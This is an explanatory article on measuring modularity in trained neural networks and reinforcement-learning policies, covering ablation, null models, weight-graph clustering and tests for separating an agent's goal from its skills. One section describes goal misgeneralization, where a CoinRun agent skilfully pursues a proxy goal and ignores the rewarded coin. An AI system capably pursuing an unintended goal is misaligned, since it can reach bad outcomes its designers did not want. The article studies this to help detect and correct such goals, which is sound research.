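# Measuring modularity in trained neural networks and reinforcement-learning policies

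## Networks, policies and the two meanings of modularity

A neural network is modular if it divides into parts, which can mean two things. A network has structural modularity when its units form groups with strong connections inside them and only weak connections between them. It has functional modularity when its parts do different jobs, so that an experimenter can impair one job and leave another intact. Brain researchers have long used both ideas, and they still dispute the link between structure and function. Artificial networks are easier to study because an experimenter can read every connection and switch off any part.

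### Units, weights and layers

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple pieces called units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b has the activation

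a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

One common choice of f returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The further a weight is from zero, whether positive or negative, the more strongly one unit affects the other.

Most networks arrange their units in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of a picture, the last gives the output, and the hidden layers lie between them. Networks for images are usually convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. This produces a map of activations, called a channel, instead of a single number. Here a channel counts as one unit, as it does in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021). The activations of a layer at one moment form a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A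 direction in this space is a pattern of activation across several units.

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that improve the network's score on its task. Usually nobody assigns jobs to units. Hod and colleagues point out that designers of image networks usually connect every channel in one layer to every channel in the next and train the whole network together, without building in any separation between sub-tasks. If such a network is modular, it became modular through training.

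### Policies, actors and critics

In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy is the network that maps each observation to probabilities over the possible actions. In a game with three moves, its output might be 10% for left, 70% for right and 20% for jump, and the agent picks its next move at random according to those probabilities.

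Training makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected, and less probable if they led to less. The designer writes the reward function, but the policy ordinarily does not receive the reward as an input. What the policy learned from the reward is stored in its weights, so the agent can run without any reward once training is over.

Many algorithms, called actor-critic methods, train a second function alongside the policy to supply the expectation in "more than expected". The policy is the actor. The second function, the critic, estimates the value of a situation, meaning the sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. The actor and critic can share most of their layers and split only near the end into two outputs, or they can be separate networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compare these two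 designs in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that separate networks learn to extract different information from the same observations. The actor mainly extracts information relevant to choosing an action, while the critic mainly extracts information about value and about how the environment changes from step to step.

In a trained agent of this kind, the actor alone chooses the moves, so a goal that steers behavior must have its effect in the layers that lead to the actor's output. This is true even though the critic may look like the obvious place to find the goal, since its output rates situations as better or worse. In the shared design, many of the layers that lead to the actor's output also serve the critic.

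### Structure without function, and function without structure

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a structurally modular network from two modules, with dense connections inside each and a limited number between them. Each module receives an image of a different handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). Training did not generally produce the division of labor that this task allows, in which each module recognizes its own digit and passes only a single bit, odd or even, to the other. The modules were only weakly specialized even when the network's structure was clearly modular, and they became strongly specialized only when the experimenters removed almost all the connections between them.

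A network could even be perfectly divided in structure with no division of labor. This would happen if its two halves had no connections between them, each half received both pictures and solved the entire task, and the network averaged their answers.

The reverse case can be shown with two hidden units. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and has two tasks, to output x and to output y. The first hidden unit has activation x + y and the second has activation x − y. Half the sum of the activations is x and half their difference is y, so the output layer can do both tasks without error. All connections into the hidden units have the same absolute strength, as do all connections out of them, so the weights contain no strongly connected groups. Switching off either unit spoils both outputs, but the tasks can still be separated by direction in activation space. The number x lies entirely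 along (1, 1), where both units rise together, and y lies along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. Removing the first direction and keeping the second destroys the output of x and leaves the output of y unchanged.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, make the same argument for networks of any size. A rotation of activation space can spread two independent computations over every unit while each still has its own subspace, a set of directions that the other does not use. A search for specialized units would find none in such a network, even though it is modular.

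### Ablation and double dissociation

The test applied to the two-unit network is called an ablation, or lesion. The experimenter disables part of a network, usually by setting activations or weights to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, trace the method to the connectionist models of the 1980s and 1990s, which psychologists damaged to see how the deficits of neurological patients might arise.

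Recording shows what a unit responds to, while ablation tests whether the unit affects behavior. A unit that responds strongly to coins carries information about coins, but later layers may not use it. Saha and colleagues describe this kind of selectivity as a proxy that most research on modularity has used instead of a causal test. If the agent stops collecting coins when the unit is turned off and starts again when it is turned back on, the unit matters for that behavior.

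One such result does not establish a separate function. If damage to part A ruins task 1 and spares task 2, part A may be specialized for task 1, but task 1 may simply be harder, so that almost any damage would ruin it first. Finding a part B whose loss ruins task 2 and spares task 1 rules out difficulty as the only explanation, because each task then survives damage that ruins the other. This pair of findings is called a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts the standard example, in which patients with lesions in Broca's area of the brain have trouble producing speech and patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. Saha and colleagues call double dissociation neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity.

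Some researchers dispute the inference. *Systemic neuropsychology*, a theoretical article on brain function, cites a substantial older literature in which double dissociations appeared in distributed networks without separable components in any strong sense. Béna and Goodman also warn that single-lesion studies, including those that show double dissociations, can mislead about cause. Selection is part of the problem, because an experimenter who tries many lesions and reports the two with the most opposite effects may have found a pair that would have turned up by chance. Neurologists are limited to injuries caused by accident and disease, but someone working on an artificial network can repeat a lesion, undo it, and compare it with hundreds of arbitrary lesions in the same network. That comparison helps greatly in judging whether the effect is unusual.

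### Why every score needs a null model

Researchers compare a modularity score with the score of a null model, which is a randomized network or a random grouping of units. The score has no meaning without this comparison, because even a network without modules gets some score.

The two-module network shows this for structure. Suppose that all possible connections exist inside each module and a tenth of the possible connections exist between the modules. For every 100 connections inside there are then 10 between, so about 91% of all connections lie inside a module. That share overstates the separation, because with two modules of equal size, random wiring that preserves each unit's number of connections would already place 50% of them inside. The modularity score Q subtracts this 50% from the 91%, which gives 0.41. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman,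 2021) derives a formula for this design that gives the same value. Under that formula, Q falls to zero when every possible connection between the modules exists, and it cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal groups. Clustering algorithms add another difficulty, because they return groups for any network, even a random one, and search for the best division available. The groups they find will therefore tend to look better than an arbitrary split even where training has produced no modules.

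Lesion experiments need a null model just as much. Disabling thirty units will usually hurt a network more than disabling three, whatever the units do, and some layers tolerate damage better than others. Setting activations to zero can also do harm by giving later layers combinations of values that never occurred in training. Hod and colleagues therefore compare each group of units that their clustering finds with random groups of the same size from the same layer. If removing the group does more damage than removing the random ones, its size and layer do not explain the difference. The group still need not have a single job, because it could be unusually important by contributing to everything the network does.

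Methods that search a network for the part that performs a function also need a comparison with untrained networks. Researchers can find a part that suffices for one task by learning a weight mask, which specifies which weights to keep and which to set to zero. This search can find a high-performing part even in a network with random weights, so Béna and Goodman checked that their masks performed substantially better in trained networks than in untrained ones.

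### A skilled agent that heads for the wrong thing

Much of the interest in whether a policy has separate parts for its goal and its skills comes from a particular kind of failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

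Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They say it occurs when an agent achieves low reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path. The first averages over agents that each pursue a candidate reward function, and the second averages over fixed rules for responding to observations. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its paths are more probable, on average, under the first explanation than under the second.

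In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and also found that an agent trained with coins in a wider range of positions goes for the coin wherever it is. The same game can therefore produce skilled agents that head for different things.

The first agent's behavior fit "move right" and "go to the end wall" equally well, so Langosco and colleagues tested which it was doing by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall and kept going right, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they share their convolutional layers. This is a reason not to infer the policy's goal from the critic's values.

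This account distinguishes the capability, which carried over to the new levels, from the goal, which did not. Langosco and colleagues say that having the right goal roughly corresponds to understanding the reward function, and capability to understanding the dynamics of the environment. The definition is entirely behavioral, so it does not imply that the network has a separate part for each. Later work also defines goals through behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that behave "as if" in pursuit of a substitute goal, where a goal is a reward function and not a component of the network.

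Two very different networks could play CoinRun in the same way. In the first, some units or directions represent the right-hand end of the level as the destination, and the rest of the network works out how to reach whatever destination is represented. Changing that destination to the coin would produce an agent that collects coins with the same skill. The second network has only a large set of responses, such as running right on open ground, jumping right at a pit, and waiting for an enemy to pass before running right. Each response combines part of the skill with part of the goal, so there is no separate destination to change, and removing the preference for going right would also remove the ability to cross the level. Both agents would ignore a coin in the middle of the level, and both would meet the definition of goal misgeneralization.

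The difference matters for correcting such an agent. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal and intact skills may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. If the goal has its own place in the network, a researcher might find it before the agent fails and change it without retraining the rest. That repair is not available if the goal has no separate place. Researchers cannot distinguish these two kinds of network by watching the agent play, but they can measure modularity inside the network, where the two differ. The question is therefore whether any boundary they find in a trained policy separates its goal from its skills or cuts across both.

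## How to tell whether a network keeps its goal apart from its capability

### Competence and selection

An agent can miss its target because it has lost the ability to reach it or because it no longer heads for it. An experimenter can distinguish these cases using a maze with two objects: the target, which the agent was rewarded for reaching during training, and another object that never brought a reward. Each episode ends when the agent touches either object or runs out of time. Competence is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches either object efficiently, for instance by a route at most 20% longer than the shortest one. Selection is the share of those efficient arrivals that are at the target. If the objects swap places in half of the mazes, an agent with no preference between them has a selection of 0.5.

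The product of the two scores is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the trained target efficiently. An ordinary performance test measures roughly this product, which cannot distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of the goal. The following invented numbers are for an agent with one part of its network removed at a time.

| Network | Competence | Selection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
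| Intact | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Without part A | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Without part B | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Without part H | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Without part A, the agent crosses the maze almost as well as before but goes to either object equally often. If part B is removed instead, the agent rarely reaches either object, but when it does, it usually still reaches the trained target. This double dissociation between choosing a target and reaching it makes the division between A and B a goal/capability boundary.

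Suppose part H controls horizontal movement and part V controls vertical movement. Without H, an agent can reach only objects directly above or below it, whatever its target. H and V are real modules, because an agent that loses one can still make the journeys that need only the other. But both belong to the agent's capability, since they would be useful for any target. Most useful parts of a policy probably behave like H when damaged, so a part like B is not hard to find. The evidence for a separate goal comes mainly from a part like A.

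Selection is also harder to measure than competence, because only episodes in which the agent arrives count toward it. In 1,000 episodes, the agent without part B arrives 200 times, which gives its selection a standard error of about 0.02. In 100 episodes it arrives 20 times, and the standard error rises to 0.07. If competence falls to zero, the agent never arrives and selection is undefined.

Even with a clean result for part A, selection may have fallen to 0.50 because the agent can no longer tell the two objects apart, a skill that an agent with the opposite preference would need too. One check is a task in which the same difference matters for something other than the destination. If the objects are red and blue, for example, the agent might also have learned that red doors open and blue doors do not. If it still chooses the right doors after losing part A, it can still tell the colors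 apart and has lost only the preference.

### The retargeting test

Retargeting changes a part of the network instead of removing it. The experimenter edits the part to specify a new target, leaves the rest of the network alone, and measures selection and competence again. If selection falls from 0.90 to 0.10 while competence stays at 0.95, the skills that used to bring the agent to the trained target now bring it to the new one. If the agent instead turns toward the new target in open corridors but gets stuck at walls, the edit has changed only some of its responses. This is likely when each response combines part of the goal with part of the skill.

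*Evolution of Modularity*, an essay on why living things divide into parts, mentions that biologists can do something similar with bacteria. Swapping the receptor circuits makes the bacteria follow different chemical gradients without needing a new way of swimming.

Retargeting, which replaces one destination with another, can also reveal a goal that ablation would hide. An agent with no destination may wander or stand still, so erasing the destination could reduce competence and make the goal look like part of the agent's ability to navigate.

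An experimenter who retargets an agent by searching for a separate edit in every maze could find edits that supply the route as well as the destination, so the test wouldn't show whether the agent can find the route itself. The experimenter should therefore find the edit in one set of mazes and test it in others. The same search on an untrained network can serve as the null model.

### What "the goal" can mean inside a network

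Suppose that a network computes the position p₁ of the trained target and the position p₂ of the other object. It then gives its route-finding layers the destination

d = g₁p₁ + g₂p₂,

where g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0. The agent heads for the trained target because only p₁ contributes to d.

The position p₁ is a goal signal, in that replacing it with the position of an empty corner sends the agent to that corner. Some maze policies contain channels that track a piece of cheese in roughly this way. But p₁ only encodes an object's location, which an agent trained to avoid that object would also need. The pair of numbers g₁ and g₂ makes the object the target. Swapping them sends the agent to the other object, wherever it is, with its skills intact.

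The position p₁ is easier to find than g₁ and g₂ because it changes from maze to maze and therefore shows up in recordings of the network's activations. In a policy that always had the same target, g₁ and g₂ never change, so training can store them in the weights, where they won't appear as a signal in recorded activations. A researcher can therefore find p₁ and use it to steer the agent without knowing why the agent goes to that object and not the other.

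Some agents also receive their target as an input. They are trained on many targets and told in each episode which one to reach, so g₁ and g₂ depend on the input, and anyone can change the target without modifying the network. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studies related agents that plan using targets generated by their own models. Most of these agents accepted the generated targets, even though some were impossible to reach. Such systems keep the target separate from the skills because their designers built them that way. The CoinRun agent had no such input, so if its goal is represented separately from its skills, training must have created that separation.

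### Why behavior alone cannot find the boundary

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent's behavior does not determine a unique division into goal and capability. So we cannot identify the goal from behavior alone and call everything else capability. They study how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies equally to an artificial agent's policy.

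An agent can be described by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) explains π, because p can return π whatever reward function it receives.

The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level could be a skilled planner with a reward for going right, or equally a planner that always overshoots, with a reward for coins. More test levels would not show which is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann find the same ambiguity even when the observer knows what the agent does in every situation.

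Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and construct three pairs that are close to the minimum:

- An indifferent planner, which returns π for any reward, with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other.
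- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the reward function in the greedy pair.

All of these are useless as accounts of what an agent wants. A short program can build each one from π, so favoring simpler accounts will not rule them out.

For any sensible pair of a planner p and a reward function R that produces the policy π, reversing both gives another pair that produces the same policy. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. An agent that wants coins and is good at reaching them behaves exactly like an agent that wants to avoid coins and is systematically wrong about how to do so. The two descriptions are about equally complex, since changing two signs turns one into the other.

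The weakest step is the claim that a sensible pair of goal and planner is more complex than the useless pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it by pointing to how intricate human biases are. If the shortest program for a policy worked by combining a goal with a planner, simplicity might favor that pair. This seems more likely for a maze agent than for a person, but simplicity still would not distinguish the pair from its reversed twin.

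They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible goal or as roughly rational behavior. Competence and selection also depend on such an assumption, because both count efficiently reaching an object as success, not as a failure to avoid it.

### How far evidence from inside the network helps

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent reveals its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she probably will. The two goals are opposites in this hand but lead to the same action. Inspecting her algorithm would show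 which goal she has. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates that chance from his behavior and calls if it is below one half.

As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this works only if the variables in Alice's algorithm mean what their names suggest. The parts of a trained network have no names, so an experimenter must infer what a part represents from what happens when its contents change. Ablation and retargeting measure these effects.

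These experiments rule out the useless pairs as descriptions of a network with a separate goal. The indifferent pair implies that no change of goal could alter the behavior, so a successful retargeting contradicts it. The greedy pair is harder to dismiss, because a policy network does end by turning action scores into a choice, and we could call the scores the reward and the final choice the planner. But the layers that compute those scores also contain the agent's ability to find its way, and removing them would destroy competence as well as selection, so the greedy pair's boundary does not separate goal from capability.

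No such experiment can rule out the reversed twin. Replacing R with another reward function R′ amounts, in the reversed description, to replacing −R with −R′, and −p(−R′) = p(R′), so the two descriptions predict the same behavior after any edit. The ambiguity is limited, because both descriptions place the boundary between reward and planner at the same point in the network. They disagree only about whether the goal side contains something the agent seeks or something it tries and fails to avoid.

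A more serious difficulty is that an overly flexible search can find any structure in any network. Researchers often use a theory called causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses a small hand-built network to explain the theory's central requirement, that the network and the algorithm have the same counterfactual behavior. If we change a variable in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network, both must give the same new output. Retargeting tests this for an algorithm in which one variable holds the destination.

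To make the corresponding change, a researcher needs a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also searched for maps between language models with random weights and an algorithm that works out which person in a sentence receives something. With a sufficiently flexible map, the models' outputs under intervention matched the algorithm's 100% of the time, even though the models had learned nothing and the structure had come from the map.

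Restricting the map, for example to linear functions, avoids this result but requires an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks do not store everything linearly. Using evidence from inside a policy therefore replaces an assumption about rational behavior with one about which edits are simple enough to count. The new assumption is easier to check, because a researcher can fix the permitted edits in advance and try them on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues also found that language models needed less complex maps as training went on, which suggests that training creates structure that simple edits can reach.

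### When training should produce a split

These tests can detect a boundary, but they give no reason to expect one. The best-known reason comes from simulated evolution. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved small circuits of logic gates by repeatedly mutating a population and favoring the circuits that computed a required function most accurately. One such function was

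(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. When this goal stayed fixed, the circuits that evolved did the job but were not very modular. In other runs the goal switched every 20 generations between that function and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). The two functions share their subproblems, which are the two XORs, and differ only in how they combine the answers. Kashtan and Alon call these modularly varying goals. Under them the population evolved modular circuits, which adapted quickly after each switch.

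Kashtan and Alon suggest that the repeated switches guide the population toward a region of possible networks where good solutions to all the goals lie close together, and that the networks in this region seem to be modular. When the goal switches, a circuit with a separate part for each XOR needs to change only the part that combines their outputs. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations, in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*.

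A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two outputs and no hidden units can illustrate why variation matters. Its first output is ax₁ + bx₂. If the only goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), any weights with a + b = 1 will do. Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so weights that start at zero end at a = b = 0.5, and the first output depends equally on both inputs. A second goal, to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), also requires a − b = 1, so the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0. By the same reasoning, the second output must depend only on the second input. Together, the two goals force the network to separate its subproblems, even if it trains on both at once.

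A policy trained to reach one kind of object resembles the circuits that evolved under a fixed goal. The positions of the walls and the target vary between levels, but the same kind of object always brings the reward. In the notation above, p₁ varies, so the network has to compute it, while g₁ and g₂ stay constant and can merge into any of the weights. We should therefore expect the policy to contain a signal for its target's location, but we have much less reason to expect a separate part that determines which object is the target. We would have more reason to expect such a part if the rewarded object changed between episodes and the agent's input indicated which one it was.

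This prediction is rough because gradient training differs from evolution in ways that probably matter. In evolution, a circuit that needs few mutations to adapt to a new goal has an advantage. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* lists this adaptability, called evolvability, among the direct advantages that could explain modularity in living things. Gradient training adjusts all the weights together and usually mixes different levels in the same update, so a network gains much less from keeping future changes small.

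How weights change may matter too. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, by Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, compared mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. Multiplication, which tends to keep weak connections weak, produced modular networks when the task was modular, while addition generally did not. Ordinary gradient training also changes weights by addition, although its steps are not random.

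The prediction is even weaker for networks with hidden units. The example with four weights has a unique solution because each weight connects an input directly to an output. A network with a hidden layer can meet both goals using units that each mix the two inputs, like the sum and difference units described earlier. Clustering or lesioning those units would then miss the separation.

Varying the goal does not always produce modules, even in simulated evolution. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* selected model gene networks first for one pattern of gene activity and then for two. Modularity rose after the change, and rose more when random disturbances affected the genes' starting state. But *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, which used targets that alternated over time, found no increase in modularity for any combination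 of settings, even when only half of the genes took part in the changing target, which should have favored a division between that half and the rest.

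## Clustering the weight graph

Findings from simulated evolution may not hold for networks trained by gradient descent, so researchers also look for modules in trained networks. The most direct method uses only the weights. An algorithm divides the units into groups, and a score measures how much of the connection weight is within the groups. Filan, Casper and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They call the property it measures clusterability, which is a form of structural modularity.

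### From network to graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a weight. Filan and colleagues treat every unit as a node, including the input pixels and the output units. An edge joins each pair of units in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so a connection of −3 counts as much as one of 3. The edges have no direction, and the graph leaves out the constant that each unit adds to its inputs.

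In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels. A small grid of weights connects one channel to another, and the weight of the edge is the sum of the absolute values in that grid. For these networks, Filan and colleagues omit the input layer and any fully connected layers at the end.

### Two scores for a division

Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight of the edge between units i and j, or zero if they have no edge. The degree dᵢ of a unit is the total weight of its edges, and the volume vol(X) of a group X is the sum of its units' degrees. If W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that lead out of X, then a division into groups X₁ to Xₖ has the score

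n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ).

Each term of the n-cut is the share of a group's weight that leads out of the group, so the n-cut lies between 0 and k, and dividing it by k gives the average share. An edge inside a group counts twice in the group's volume because both of its ends are there.

For weighted edges and any number of groups, the modularity score Q is

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m) δᵢⱼ.

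Here m is the total weight of all edges, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the expected weight between i and j if connections were random but every unit kept its degree. Neuroscientists use the same score on networks of living neurons, as in *Role of connectivity anisotropies in the dynamics of cultured neuronal networks* (2025).

Suppose units a and c feed units b and d. The weights from a to b and from c to d are 3, and the weights from a to d and from c to b are 1. Every unit has degree 4, and the edges have a total weight of 8. If we group a with b and c with d, each group has a volume of 8 and a weight of 2 leading out, so n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Edges within the groups have 6/8 of the total weight, compared with 1/2 expected by chance, so Q is 6/8 − 1/2 = 0.25. Grouping a with d and b with c cuts the strong connections, which raises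 n-cut to 1.5 and lowers Q to −0.25.

When all k groups have the same volume, Q equals 1 − 1/k − n-cut/k, so for a fixed k the two scores rank such divisions identically. They differ when k can change. Putting every unit in one group gives an n-cut of 0, the best possible score, because no edge leaves the group, so the researcher must fix k before minimizing n-cut. The same single group has a Q of 0, which other divisions can exceed, so the researcher can choose k by maximizing Q.

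### Spectral clustering

A large network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, and no known method finds the one with the lowest n-cut quickly. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem in three steps:

1. Compute the matrix L = I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix, A contains the edge weights and D has the units' degrees on its diagonal.
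2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the lowest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every unit, and a low eigenvalue means that strongly connected units receive similar numbers.
3. Treat the k numbers of each unit as its coordinates, and use a standard algorithm called k-means to group units whose coordinates are close together.

In the four-unit example with k = 2, the first eigenvector has eigenvalue 0 and assigns 1 to every unit. The second has eigenvalue 0.5 and assigns 1 to a and b and −1 to c and d. Units a and b therefore have coordinates (1, 1), and c and d have (1, −1), so k-means finds the better grouping. The worse grouping corresponds to the third eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.5, which the algorithm does not use when k = 2.

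### Shuffled weights as the null model

A network with many zero weights and a few large ones is easier to divide than one with equal weights everywhere, even if the large weights are in random places. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues make 50 shuffled versions of each trained network, then cluster each version and compute its n-cut. They shuffle weights randomly within each layer, which preserves the layer's set of weights and changes only which units they connect. They call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled versions, and use "absolute clusterability" for the n-cut alone.

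The four-unit network is too small to pass this test. Its weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1 can be assigned to the four connections in six ways. In two of them, the strong connections join separate pairs of units, and the best n-cut is 0.5. In the other four, the strong connections share a unit, and the best n-cut is about 1.07. A third of the arrangements therefore match the original network, even though it has the lowest n-cut possible with these weights.

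Large networks have the opposite problem. A layer connecting 256 units to another 256 has 65,536 weights, and its shuffles all have nearly the same n-cut. A trained network can have a lower n-cut than every shuffle while being only slightly easier to divide, so the size of the difference matters as well as its statistical significance.

### How clusterable trained networks are

An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), studied fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Ten networks were trained on each of three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and grayscale photographs (CIFAR-10). A second phase of training added pruning, which sets weak weights to zero until 90% of all weights are zero. The analysis divided each network into 4 groups and compared it with 320 shuffled versions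 of itself.

All 10 clothing networks and 7 of the 10 digit networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles. Only 1 of the 10 photograph networks did, and 5 had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffles, meaning they were less clusterable. The photograph networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly. Another ten photograph networks trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. They were no more accurate, yet 9 of them had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles, so poor learning alone does not explain the first ten networks' scores.

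Even the clear differences were small. The clothing networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 1.88, against 1.99 for their shuffled versions, so about 47% of a group's weight led out of it instead of 50%. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

In 2021, Filan and colleagues used 12 groups and 50 shuffles, and trained five networks under each condition. Some conditions added a penalty on large weights, using either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). The results for the digit classifiers were:

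| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Before training, such networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning lowered the n-cut of the trained networks by more than 1, but it lowered that of their shuffles by almost as much, so most of the drop came from having fewer connections. Dropout widened the gap between trained networks and their shuffles more than pruning did, from 0.30 to 0.90 in pruned networks. Even with both pruning and dropout, about 70% of a group's weight led out of the group.

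The results for convolutional networks were less consistent. After pruning, none of the 40 small networks that Filan and colleagues tested had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, although all 10 of those with an L2 penalty had done so before pruning. They also trained a larger design, VGG, on photographs. It was reliably more clusterable than its shuffles only with both dropout and pruning, when its n-cut averaged 6.34, against 7.98 for the shuffles.

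Filan and colleagues also analyzed six large networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. The largest difference was in ResNet-18, which scored 7.90 against an average of 8.51. ResNet-34 scored 6.318 against an average of 6.375, a difference of dozens of standard deviations but less than 1%. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94. Filan and colleagues attribute its low score to its architecture, which would mean that its designers supplied most of the structure.

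### Where the clusters come from

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two narrowed images of digits side by side. In one dataset both digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other the digits were random, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task lets a network process each half separately before combining the results. After pruning, networks trained on this task had n-cuts that were on average 0.72 lower than those of their shuffled versions, compared with 0.11 lower for the first task.

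Clothing images gave weaker support. The difference from the shuffles was 0.41 when the two halves were independent and 0.35 when they matched, but the networks with independent halves had the higher n-cut. Another experiment went against the related idea that different regions specialize in different kinds of input. Networks that learned both to count vertical lines and to recognize digits had an average n-cut of 7.96, between the averages for networks that learned only lines (7.36) and only digits (8.88). Specialized regions should have made it lower than both.

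Clusters can also form without any obvious sub-tasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning their n-cuts matched those of their shuffles. With 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorized every label, and all 10 were more clusterable than all of their shuffles. Their n-cuts averaged 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles. Gradient updates alone can't be the cause, since clusters appeared only when a network learned something. But random labels contain no natural sub-tasks, and the memorizing networks were about as clusterable as the digit classifiers. A low n-cut is therefore poor evidence that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

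Pruning explains some of the effect, because it removed connections in a pattern that made the networks easier to divide. Shuffling only the non-zero weights, which kept the pruned connections at zero, gave a lower n-cut than shuffling all the weights. The trained networks had an even lower n-cut, so the placement of the remaining weights also contributed.

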